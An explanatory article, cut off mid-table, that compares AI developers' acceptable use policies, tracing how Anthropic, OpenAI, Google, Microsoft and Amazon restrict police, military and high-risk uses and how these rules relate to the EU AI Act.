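# Use-based and customer-based restrictions in AI developers' acceptable use policies

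## What does an acceptable use policy restrict?

An acceptable use policy is the part of an AI developer's contract or licence that sets out what its models may not be used for. Some developers call it a usage policy or a prohibited use policy. Most of these policies cover foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The same model can draft a school newsletter or sort surveillance footage, so developers set limits by contract. Some limits concern what a buyer does with the model, and others concern who may buy it. Most developers use both. Klyman (2024) points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that websites and providers of public computers have long had similar policies.

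### How a policy binds

A policy has legal force only through a contract or licence. Some developers, including Google, keep one standalone policy document for all their models. The image company Midjourney puts its restrictions in its general terms of service, and Meta put its restrictions on Llama 2 in that model's licence. Model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish alongside models, often list "out-of-scope" uses too, but Klyman notes that they are not enforceable contracts.

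The customer is the person or organisation that contracts for access to a model, either directly with the developer or through an intermediary (a cloud provider, reseller, contractor or routing service). An end user is someone who uses a product the customer has built on the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers all three because it applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's services, including people who reach its model Claude through a cloud provider or inside another firm's product.

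Developers also control who may give others access to their models. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, a platform needs the company's prior approval to give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but a firm that only builds the models into its own application does not. Intermediaries can also pass the terms along. Databricks, a data platform company, hosts a copy of an earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its documentation. Contracts between developers and intermediaries often contain further use restrictions, according to Klyman, and it is unclear how far those contracts alter the public policy.

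After a suspected breach, Anthropic may warn the user, slow or limit the service, or suspend or end access. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it lets users appeal. Reuters reported in *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations.

Sanctions are weaker for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the terms of five such model families. A breach of the Llama 4 rules can end the licence. Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models provides for warnings and removal, but the model cards do not refer to it, and the models come under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence without use restrictions. Developers also have few ways to see what happens on other people's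 computers. Klyman notes that these licences rest on copyright, and that it is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model. He still expects most companies to comply to avoid legal risk.

### Uses, customers and the grid

A use-based restriction forbids or conditions an activity, whoever carries it out. Anthropic's ban on designing weapons is one.

A customer-based restriction refuses or limits service because of who the customer is, regardless of how they use the service. Some depend on location. For example, Anthropic forbids customers from providing access that violates its list of supported regions. Others depend on size, such as the Llama 2 licence's rule that a company whose product has more than 700 million monthly users must apply to Meta for a special licence, according to *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025).

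A mixed restriction names both a customer and a use, such as facial recognition by police.

A grid with a row for every customer and a column for every use shows how the three kinds of restriction differ. A use-based restriction rules out a whole column, a customer-based restriction rules out a whole row, and a mixed restriction rules out a single cell. The grid below applies three invented rules: nobody may predict which individuals will commit crimes, companies whose owners are based in country X get no service, and police may not use facial recognition.

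| Customer | Payroll help | Report summaries | Facial recognition | Forecast of who will offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail chain | Open | Open | Open | Closed (use) |
| Police department | Open | Open | Closed (mixed) | Closed (use) |
| Company owned from country X | Closed (customer) | Closed (customer) | Closed (customer) | Closed (customer and use) |

Suppose a police department asks for all four services. The developer will help it with payroll and with summarising reports, but won't sell it the forecast, which no customer can buy, or facial recognition, which the retail chain can still buy. The department might therefore try to obtain facial recognition through a private contractor, and the developer would have to decide whether the contractor counts as police. A ban on selling facial recognition to any customer would avoid that decision.

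Real policies fill in the police row differently. Anthropic forbids the uses in the last two columns for every customer, so no one may use Claude for predictive policing or for facial recognition that tracks people without their consent. But it also states that its rules do not categorically exclude any industry. The police department can therefore use Claude for payroll, and for summarizing reports as long as the summaries do not suggest whom to investigate or arrest, which Anthropic also forbids.

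OpenAI's bans on particular uses are narrower. No customer may identify people in public spaces by live biometric scanning, or predict crimes from profiling alone. OpenAI tells customers in *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* that both practices also appear in the EU's AI Act. It also requires prior approval for any use for law enforcement purposes, a restriction based on both the use and the customer. A police department would probably have to ask before it summarised crime reports. It is less clear whether payroll for police officers is a "law enforcement purpose", and OpenAI does not say. Any exception OpenAI grants covers only "the approved partner, use, and conditions".

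Developers permit many uses only under conditions. These are called high-risk uses because they affect a person's rights, health, money or livelihood. Anthropic lists eleven areas in which advice and decisions are high-risk, including credit, housing and employment. The usual conditions are disclosure, meaning that the person affected learns that AI was involved, and human review, meaning that a qualified person checks the model's output and can change it before it takes effect. These conditions do not apply to backend tasks, which are internal work, such as drafting, summarising or accounting, that does not itself advise or decide about a particular person. Running the police payroll would normally count as a backend task, but using the model to set an officer's pay would not.

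Developers can also allow otherwise restricted uses for selected customers. Verified access programmes relax safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic runs one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Governments can get separate terms. Anthropic reserves the right to adapt its use restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The broadest term of this kind is an "all lawful purposes" clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits.

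Use and customer rules differ from content rules, which forbid a type of output, such as sexually explicit text, whatever the purpose. They also differ from the model's refusals, which follow from what Klyman calls a model behaviour policy. A developer implements that policy by training the model to decline certain requests or by filtering its answers. Refusals often do not match breaches of the acceptable use policy. Anthropic tells users that a blocked request does not necessarily mean they have violated its policy. But a company barred by a customer rule breaches the policy even by requesting an ordinary invoice, which the model would write for anyone.

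### Klyman's 2024 survey

Klyman counted the restrictions in these policies in spring 2024. Developers have since rewritten many of the policies, so the counts are out of date, but they show how much the policies varied at the time.

He started with an existing list of foundation model developers and checked the terms of service on each developer's website. If the terms contained restrictions that plausibly covered the developer's models, he treated that passage as the policy. If not, he checked the licence of the developer's main model. If the licence had none either, he followed any reference to a separate document and accepted the document only if the reference made it binding. He found policies from 30 developers, 19 of them headquartered in the United States. Twelve of the 30 released the weights of their main model.

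He then read every policy line by line and listed each distinct use it prohibited. On a second pass, he marked which developers named each use, counting a match only where the wording was nearly identical. The list had 127 restrictions. Anthropic named 69 of them, OpenAI and Cohere named 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named 6.

A policy that lists more prohibited uses is not necessarily stricter, because all 30 developers prohibited illegal content in general terms, so even the shortest policy covered a great deal that it did not name. Klyman found explicit bans on misinformation or disinformation in 26 policies but on child sexual abuse material or other harm to children in only 21, and suggested that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. The general bans weaken that inference.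 The gap may partly reflect drafting, since a ban on illegal content already covers child sexual abuse material but not most false statements.

Differences between policies create work for companies that distribute several developers' models. Amazon's cloud service distributed models from seven of the developers. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the 127 restrictions, counting a match when both policies included a restriction or neither did. Amazon would have had to enforce several substantially different policies at once, and Klyman found little evidence that such companies had built the tools to do so.

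Klyman also found that developers use these policies to keep out competitors and whole industries. Sixteen of the 30 prohibited customers from building a competing service. Another six prohibited only the use of their model's outputs to train other models. He argued that bans on weapons work and certain kinds of surveillance could stop arms makers, spyware companies and intelligence contractors from using the models.

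These rules mostly restrict uses, though, rather than customers. A ban on producing weapons does not stop an arms manufacturer from using the model for its accounts. The manufacturer loses the uses closest to its business, which may be the only ones it wanted, so from outside it can look as if the company itself is banned. The competitor rules work in much the same way. OpenAI's current policy forbids customers from using its models' outputs to train a substitute for those models, but allows research, software development and benchmarking, so the policy does not by itself exclude a rival laboratory as a customer.

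Published policies can also make a restriction on an industry look firmer than it is. In an earlier post on the same survey, Klyman warned that a company in a restricted industry may privately negotiate a more permissive contract. Only the developer and its client would then know what the model is used for, because regulators and the public see only the general policy.

Customer-based restrictions are harder to count in a survey of acceptable use policies, because many of them appear elsewhere. For example, Klyman listed Alibaba's Qwen-VL among the models that had no acceptable use policy, but its licence restricted use by firms with more than 100 million users.

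### What later counts add

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and sorted the restrictions into 15 broad categories. Anthropic's terms had restrictions in all 15, OpenAI's in 13, Google's in 10, DeepSeek's in 8 and xAI's in 7. Only four categories appeared in all five sets of terms: illegal activity, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the platform. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a category for criminal justice and surveillance, although Google had a single clause against monitoring people without their consent.

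The ranking favours Anthropic and OpenAI because Davidson and colleagues took their categories from those two companies' terms. All 15 categories also describe activities or conditions on them, so the comparison covers use-based restrictions (the columns of the grid) but not customer-based ones (the rows).

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers both customer-based and use-based restrictions. It scores 13 companies on whether they disclose each of 100 items, including a description of who can and cannot use the model through its main distribution channels and a list of permitted, restricted and prohibited uses. All 13 companies earned the points for these two items, though the average total score was only about 40 out of 100. The index does not measure how many customers or uses a company excludes.

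The same index has three other items on acceptable use policies: how the company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and how the rules vary by region. The companies did less well on these, and averaged 69% across all five items. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also found enforcement to be a weak point. Among the 13 providers it reviewed, the leaders had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations, and the rest had made limited progress.

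## How did rules for police and militaries shift from customers to uses?

In September 2023, Anthropic barred police forces from using Claude for almost all purposes. It now has no rule against police forces as such and instead prohibits certain activities for every customer. Other large developers also rewrote their police and military rules, but not all of them shifted from restricting customers to restricting uses. OpenAI dropped a ban on military work and later required approval for it. Google withdrew pledges about particular uses. Microsoft and Amazon restricted police use of facial recognition.

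### Anthropic's police rule from 2023 to 2026

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from using Claude for "any law enforcement application", but exempted some uses by law enforcement organisations in the United States. They could use it for back office work such as call centre support, document summarisation and accounting. They could also use it to analyse data for "the location of missing persons and other applications", as long as the work did not impair anyone's liberty, civil liberties or human rights.

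This was a mixed restriction, but it was so broad that it nearly excluded the customer. Anthropic made an exception for accounting, so it apparently counted even a police force's accounting as a law enforcement application. On that reading, a Canadian police force could not have used Claude for its bookkeeping.

The same policy banned several activities for every business, including covert tracking, facial recognition to track people, predictive policing, and parole or sentencing decisions. It also banned battlefield management software, which helps commanders follow and direct a battle. These bans remained when the general police ban ended.

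Anthropic said in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) that it was letting police in more countries use its products for a limited set of tasks. The June 2024 text kept the ban, now on "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", but no longer limited the exceptions to American agencies. Anthropic also added internal training to the back-office examples and human trafficking cases to the missing-person exception. It tightened the policy by changing "other applications" to "other related applications", because a police lawyer could have read the 2023 wording as permission for any data analysis that respected civil liberties.

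A second text from June 2024 has the same police clause, but Anthropic added the paragraph that allows separate terms for some government customers.

The larger change came on 15 September 2025, when Anthropic dropped the general ban and its exceptions and instead named the purposes it prohibited. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses were permitted. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* reported that the section's heading now referred to "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes". Anthropic wrote that the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited".

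In the current version of its usage policy, Anthropic states the principle behind the new design. The policy "focuses on how our products and services are used" and excludes no industry or line of business as such, as long as the customer follows its rules. This assurance applies more clearly to a weapons company than to a police force, which is not an industry or a line of business, but no clause in the policy excludes police forces either. The assurance covers only the usage policy, and Anthropic still excludes some companies by location and ownership under a separate policy on supported regions.

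Anthropic tightened its rules on police activities at the same time. It had earlier banned "determinations" in criminal justice, giving parole and sentencing as examples. It now bans making or suggesting decisions at any stage, from investigation to release. The tracking ban now extends to a person's property, movements, online activities and associations, and it also covers data already collected. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that a company searching old logs or chat histories to follow individuals therefore falls under the same ban as one tracking them live. Anthropic also forbids building or improving tools for these kinds of surveillance.

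The table sets the main clauses side by side.

| Subject | September 2023 | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police work in general | Banned, with exceptions for US agencies | Banned, with exceptions not limited to the US | No general ban | No general ban |
| Back office work | Allowed by name | Allowed by name | Allowed, according to the announcement | Allowed unless it serves a banned purpose |
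| Missing-person searches | Allowed by name | Allowed by name, including trafficking cases | Not named | Not named |
| Criminal justice decisions | Ban on parole and sentencing decisions | Ban on determinations, including parole and sentencing | Ban on determinations | Ban on making or suggesting decisions at any stage |
| Tracking without consent | Ban covers location, behaviour and communication | Ban covers location, emotional state and communication | Same three subjects as in 2024 | Ban adds movements, online activities, associations and stored data |

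These changes also affect private companies. Suppose a software firm sells police a tool that recommends whom to arrest. Under the 2024 text, the firm could have argued that it was not itself carrying out an "official" law enforcement application. Anthropic now bans the recommendation itself, so the firm breaks the rule whether or not it counts as police.

### Did only the wording change in 2025?

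Anthropic's claim holds for these ordinary police tasks. Both before and after the rewrite, police could use Claude for accounting and for summarising documents, but not for predictive policing or parole decisions.

It is harder to defend for police tasks that Anthropic had never listed, such as translating a witness interview, drafting a warrant application, or planning patrols from city-wide crime statistics. The 2024 text prohibited these unless they counted as back office work or related to a missing-person search. Read literally, the rewrite allowed more than the old text, because it permitted any such task that didn't fall under a named prohibition.

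Anthropic's treatment of civil liberties shows the same reversal. In 2023 and 2024, police could use the missing-person exception only if they respected people's rights. Under the current policy, Anthropic bans any law enforcement application that "violates or impairs" those rights, and police no longer need to find their task on a list of exceptions.

Anthropic may always have interpreted its old exceptions broadly. Its 2025 announcement referred to "back-office and analytical use cases that were already permitted", although the only analysis the 2024 text explicitly allowed was for missing persons and related work. If staff had already been approving other kinds of analysis, the rewrite brought the text into line with practice. Determining whether they had would require the company's record of decisions on police requests.

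For missing-person searches, by contrast, the rewrite may have taken a permission away. The 2024 policy let police analyse data to find missing people, but it also banned tracking anyone's location without consent, which a missing person usually cannot give. A reader had to assume that the specific permission overrode the general ban. Anthropic then deleted the permission, which left the ban without an exception. In autumn 2025, a police force could still have pointed to the company's assurance that nothing had changed.

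That argument is weaker now. Suppose police want Claude to use a missing teenager's phone records to work out where she went. They would be following her movements through previously collected data, without her consent. Anthropic names "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" as an example of what the tracking ban covers. The policy still allows some activities, including tracking that people have agreed to, aggregated or anonymised analysis, journalism, and legal research by police or courts. The search fits none of these unless the teenager had agreed to share her location, and even then her agreement might not extend to the police. The policy has no provision for a parent to consent on a child's behalf.

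On a plain reading, Anthropic now forbids a search that it once expressly allowed. A softer reading is possible, because "target or track" could refer only to surveillance directed against a person, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. It would also be odd for Anthropic to withdraw such a sympathetic permission without mentioning it. Still, a cautious police force would ask for written terms before starting. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* describes terms of this kind and gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what selected government bodies may be allowed to do. Meanwhile, the force could use Claude to draft a public appeal or translate leaflets.

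### How the 2026 rules treat an arms maker

Anthropic's 2023, 2024 and 2026 policies ban certain activities rather than excluding armed forces or arms makers as customers. The 2023 policy barred customers from designing, marketing, using or helping to distribute weapons. The 2024 policy barred them from producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons.

The next version was more specific. *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes that version's bans on developing delivery processes for weapons and on evading controls to acquire them. It also banned making high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

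Since November 2026, Anthropic has also explicitly barred customers from developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", where fire control means aiming and firing a weapon. Customers also may not mount weapons on drones or other vehicles.

| Task | Status under the 2026 policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying staff at salaries already set | Open | The model makes no decision about anyone |
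| Ranking job applicants | Open with conditions | Hiring is a high-risk use, so human review and disclosure are required |
| Writing a brochure for lawful buyers | Probably open | Anthropic bans only illegal sales of conventional weapons |
| Designing the vehicle's heating | Unclear | It depends on whether the ban covers the whole vehicle |
| Designing the turret | Closed | This is weapons design |
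| Writing the targeting software | Closed | Anthropic names targeting |

In 2024 Anthropic's policy banned marketing weapons, which on its face covered lawful sales material such as a brochure. The current policy has a longer list of restrictions but no such ban, so it is less strict on this point.

The heating in an armed vehicle is a harder case. Anthropic forbids work on the "weapons functionalities of weapons systems", which suggests that work on a system's other functions is acceptable. But the same sentence also forbids designing systems intended to deliver lethal or destructive force, and an armed vehicle may be such a system.

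A software company with no other defence business could not use Claude for the targeting code either, so Anthropic does not need to decide whether that company counts as an arms maker.

### Reasons and objections

Anthropic has presented all three rewrites mainly as attempts to be clearer. In 2026 it said it had also drawn on new patterns of misuse it had seen over the previous year in influence operations, surveillance and weapons development.

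Anthropic's political rules changed in a similar way, which suggests that the police rewrite was part of a wider move away from banning whole fields. The 2023 policy banned political campaigning and lobbying. In 2025, after users complained that this obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing, Anthropic narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive activity and the targeting of voters. Rijo reports that the 2026 version no longer has the rule against personalised vote targeting.

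A policy change can still harm customers when it is called a clarification. Cornelißen warns product teams that a client or their own lawyers can hold them to anything the policy now states explicitly. A supplier of police software that had relied on vague wording would have to reassess its product.

US officials objected instead to Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance. Gizmodo, summarising a Semafor report from September 2025, wrote that the limits had caused problems for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. One administration official complained that Anthropic was making a moral judgement about how law enforcement agencies do their work. These agencies could already use Claude for some purposes, including cybersecurity. Anthropic restricted domestic surveillance both before and after the rewrite, so removing the general police ban did little to satisfy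 these officials.

The disagreement is partly about whether a developer should forbid what the law allows. Anthropic requires the consent of the person tracked, which a court's warrant does not provide. Gizmodo contrasted this with OpenAI's policy at the time, which restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" and so may have allowed monitoring that a court had authorised. OpenAI now bars monitoring individuals' private information "without their authorization", so the two companies' general rules are closer than they were. OpenAI can still make exceptions for police customers.

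Gizmodo defended Anthropic's position as a matter of both ethics and legal self-protection, since police have sometimes carried out surveillance without warrants and a company that supplied the tools could be drawn into those cases. The argument is weaker for surveillance with a warrant, which Anthropic also bans.

### OpenAI brought back a check on the customer

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" and weapons development as activities with a high risk of physical harm. The ban on "military and warfare" was written as a rule about use, but it came close to excluding militaries as customers, because an army's supply office could not easily tell whether a spreadsheet of its boot inventory counted as "military".

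OpenAI removed the phrase on 10 January 2024 but kept a ban on using its service to develop or use weapons. In its changelog, OpenAI describes the revision as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service, and does not mention the military. In a later post, OpenAI argued that some national security work suited its mission, and cited a project with DARPA, the US military's research agency, to help cyber defenders protect critical networks. The weapons ban allows such a project, which a ban on military work might have ruled out.

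Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who works on the safety of AI systems, argued at the time that the change was more than a clarification. She said the old policy had clearly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. Judging by the text alone, she was right that the new policy prohibited less. Planning troop movements, for example, is military work but need not involve developing or using a weapon.

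OpenAI has since added approval requirements, a different kind of control. Its October 2025 policy required approval for national security or intelligence purposes, and since 20 November 2026 OpenAI has also required it for law enforcement purposes. The *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says OpenAI was incorporating approval requirements from its existing national security principles. The new rule took effect eight days after Anthropic stated that its own policy concerns how products are used.

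OpenAI decides whether to approve a use based on who the partner is, what it proposes to do, which safeguards apply and what commitments it makes about compliance. Approved customers must preserve human judgement in high-stakes decisions, including those about the use of force. They may not use the models for mass domestic surveillance or to escape legal oversight.

In its principles for such partnerships, OpenAI argues that AI can help governments protect people and enforce the law, but can also concentrate state power and make officials' mistakes more harmful. It wants accountable democratic institutions to set the limits.

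The objection to this arrangement is that outsiders cannot see how it works in a particular case. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of its Pentagon contract and was in effect asking the public to trust it. The new rule has the same problem, because OpenAI has published the factors it will consider but its policy does not commit it to publishing the approvals or their terms.

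OpenAI's weapons rule is broader than Anthropic's on procurement. OpenAI forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use", including for conventional weapons, and its October 2025 policy has the same wording. An army officer using the model to draft a tender for rifles would therefore need an exception. Anthropic bans acquiring conventional weapons only where doing so is illegal or evades controls.

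It is unclear how firmly OpenAI's weapons ban applies to government customers, because the company may grant exceptions to "certain restrictions" and does not list which ones. It requires human judgement over the use of force, which suggests that some approved work will at least relate to decisions about using force.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

In February 2025, Google removed limits on uses from its AI principles. It had published the principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. They listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Both pledges applied regardless of the buyer. But they were promises about Google's own conduct, and customers did not agree to them as they do to an acceptable use policy.

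Google replaced the list with general commitments to human oversight, international law and human rights. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the change by citing global competition over AI. They argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning its self-imposed limits. The commitment to human rights may still rule out some weapons work, but Google has to interpret it case by case, whereas the old pledge named weapons directly.

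Google kept its separate rules for customers when it dropped these principles. Its November 2025 terms still contained the clause against monitoring people without their consent, which Davidson and colleagues included in their count.

Microsoft has restricted a particular use by particular customers. In 2020 it said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law, grounded in human rights, governed the technology. In May 2024 it added a similar restriction to the rules for its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. The rules banned facial recognition "by or for" US police departments, so a department could not avoid the ban by hiring a contractor. For police anywhere in the world, they also banned real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, in uncontrolled settings. These bans did not cover police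 outside the United States who used fixed cameras. American police could still use the service to summarise reports, subject to Microsoft's other rules.

In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of the facial recognition in Rekognition, its image analysis service, for one year. It said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass suitable rules. The American Civil Liberties Union called for a broader moratorium until the technology's dangers had been dealt with. In May 2021 Amazon extended the suspension until further notice.

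The suspension bars police from comparing faces in criminal investigations but lets them use Rekognition's other features. Amazon also exempted efforts to find missing people and rescue trafficking victims, which Anthropic explicitly allowed until 2025.

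## How are restricted decisions separated from backend tasks?

A health insurer could use the same language model to balance its accounts, summarise a patient's file and refuse to pay for an operation. Developers usually don't restrict the accounting but attach conditions to the refusal. The summary is harder to classify, because it may be the only thing the doctor reads before signing the refusal.

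Developers have used six tests to sort such tasks. Anthropic has tried all six since 2024, and its current policy combines four of them.

### Six tests

One method is to list the tasks a customer may carry out, as Anthropic did for police back-office work until September 2025. A list is quick to check, but it sorts tasks by name rather than effect, so "document summarisation" covers summaries of both a police force's parking policy and the evidence against a suspect.

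Another test is who receives the output. In August 2025 Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing output and not to dealings between businesses. A bank therefore needed a reviewer when it used Claude to advise savers, but not when it used Claude to brief its own analysts. The test works badly when an output starts inside a company and later affects a consumer. Suppose an insurer buys risk scores from a software firm and a clerk uses them to raise a customer's premium. The customer never sees the scores, which pass only between businesses. Anthropic's 2024 policy covered this case because it required review of "decisions made about an individual" as well as content for the public.

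Anthropic's current policy instead restricts outputs that are themselves the advice or decision. It excludes internal drafting, research, summarising and analysis, unless the result is the final recommendation. For example, a paralegal can have Claude summarise a lease for a solicitor without meeting any conditions, but a qualified person must check Claude's advice on whether to sue before the firm sends it to the tenant.

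A separate exclusion lets customers have the model carry out a decision that a person has already made, or apply a fixed rule or formula, as long as the model "exercises no judgment about the individual". This covers rejecting every claim that arrives more than 90 days after treatment, but not rejecting every claim for unnecessary treatment, because somebody has to judge what was necessary.

Unlike the other tests, human review makes a high-risk decision, such as hiring, permissible without turning it into a backend task. Anthropic asks that the reviewer have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying work. The reviewer must "meaningfully review" the recommendation and remains responsible for the result. The criminal justice decisions that Anthropic bans outright remain banned even with human review.

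The last test is whether the outcome wholly favours the person concerned. Where the law permits, Anthropic waives review for paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. The waiver does not cover loans, jobs or housing, so a bank still needs a reviewer to approve a mortgage. Partial payments and approvals with conditions do not qualify. The waiver applies only to review, so the customer apparently still has to tell the person that AI was involved.

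### The eleven high-risk areas

These tests matter only where a task falls in one of the areas that Anthropic treats as high-risk.

| Area | What triggers the conditions |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising an individual on their rights or their case; preparing documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosing, recommending or changing treatment, interpreting symptoms or test results |
| Finance | Recommending specific investments to an individual; advising on their taxes or preparing their return |
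| Credit | Approving, refusing or setting the terms of a loan; producing a credit score for that purpose |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy, deciding a claim or coverage, cancelling or refusing to renew |
| Housing | Ranking or deciding applications, ending a tenancy, starting an eviction or foreclosure |
| Employment | Screening, hiring, promoting, appraising or disciplining; setting pay, hours or shifts |
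| Education and credentials | Deciding admissions, grading decisive exams, granting licences, finding misconduct |
| Healthcare access | Setting waiting list or triage priority; deciding eligibility for treatment |
| Public benefits and services | Deciding eligibility for benefits or essential services, or the amount |
| Legal status and adjudication | Deciding civil, administrative or arbitration cases, or immigration, asylum and citizenship status |

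The legal, medical and finance entries mostly concern advice, and the other eight mostly concern decisions. The table covers only work about particular people, so telling a retired teacher to sell her bonds is a high-risk recommendation, but explaining how index funds work is general information. The model may explain a diagnosis a doctor has already given, as long as it does not add its own. Multiple-choice exams are exempt from the grading rule, presumably because marking them takes no judgement.

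Rijo notes that the eleven areas replaced seven broader categories, one of which was automatically generated media content. In the 2024 text, Anthropic described the categories loosely, for example as uses "related to" insurance claims processing or "affecting" healthcare decisions. A claims department could not easily tell from those words whether sorting its post counted. Further down, Anthropic required review only for advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affected individuals. The 2026 version puts that limit into the definitions of the areas, so a department can check a task against a list of verbs.

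In November 2026 Anthropic also added conditions for hardware that acts on the model's output without a person's approval. The conditions cover vehicles in shared spaces, machinery that could injure someone, hazardous energy or materials, devices that act on the body, safety systems and industrial plant. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, but nobody has to approve each movement. The equipment must also enforce its own limits on things like speed and dose. The conditions don't apply to a factory that has Claude write instructions for a robot arm if a qualified person checks the instructions before the arm runs them.

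### OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions

OpenAI has separate rules for advice and actions. It forbids building or offering a tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". An action here means any decision, transaction, submission or other step that materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. OpenAI lists twelve sensitive areas as examples, including insurance, employment, migration and law enforcement.

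Before November 2026, the rule referred to high-stakes "decisions", as OpenAI's text from a year earlier shows. The new word suits AI agents, which carry out tasks in other software. An agent that submits someone's asylum application has arguably decided nothing, but a mistake in the form could make the applicant lose the case. OpenAI's guidance for ChatGPT agent, *Using Operator in line with our policies*, uses a looser phrase, barring automated decisions in sensitive domains "without human involvement".

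OpenAI's rule covers more than Anthropic's in some ways but requires less in others. It has no list of excluded tasks and no exemption for favourable outcomes, so a fully automatic claim payment is arguably a breach. But OpenAI does not describe what the reviewer of an action must know or do, and the rule does not require customers to tell the person affected that AI was involved. Customers must also decide for themselves whether a summary "materially affects" anyone.

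### What EU law exempts

The European Union's AI Act also separates decisions from preparation. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. Under the Act's Article 6(3), a listed system escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, any one of which can qualify a system:

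- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The law firm Freshfields cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, counts indexing, searching and translating documents as preparatory tasks.

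A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A program that sorts job applications by how well each applicant is likely to perform would therefore be high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision, while one that sorts them by language could be exempt.

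Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, a provider could not claim the exemption simply by adding a human reviewer, because the Act already requires human review of high-risk systems. Nor could it claim the exemption by splitting one system into parts that look harmless. If the parts together influence key aspects of a decision, the whole system would be high-risk, including any part that would have been exempt alone. A preparatory part would keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" an individual case.

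That last condition is much stricter than Anthropic's exclusion for internal work, which depends on whether the summary is the final recommendation. The Commission would consider whether the summary influenced the recommendation.

The Act and acceptable use policies also apply at different times. Under the Act, the company that builds a system classifies it by its intended purpose before selling it, and the European Commission's text requires a company that claims the exemption to document its reasons. An acceptable use policy covers what the customer does with the system. A tool sold for indexing could be exempt under the Act, but a customer who used it to decide claims could still breach Anthropic's policy.

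The high-risk rules for Annex III will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The original date was 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* attributes the delay to an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards for these systems were not ready. Until the rules apply, a developer's contract may be the more immediate constraint on a European customer.

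### Eight tasks at a health insurer

The table applies the tests to eight tasks. "Yes" means the test points towards lighter treatment, and a dash means the task produces no outcome for the member. The list of permitted tasks is the one Anthropic wrote for police in 2024, used here for illustration. The final column gives the most likely result under Anthropic's current policy.

| Task | On the list? | Stays inside the business? | Short of a decision? | No judgement about the member? | Wholly favourable? | Free of Anthropic's review rule? |
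|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a medical file for the doctor who will decide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | – | Yes |
| Reconcile the month's payments to hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Rank claims for fraud investigators | No | Yes | Yes | No | – | Probably |
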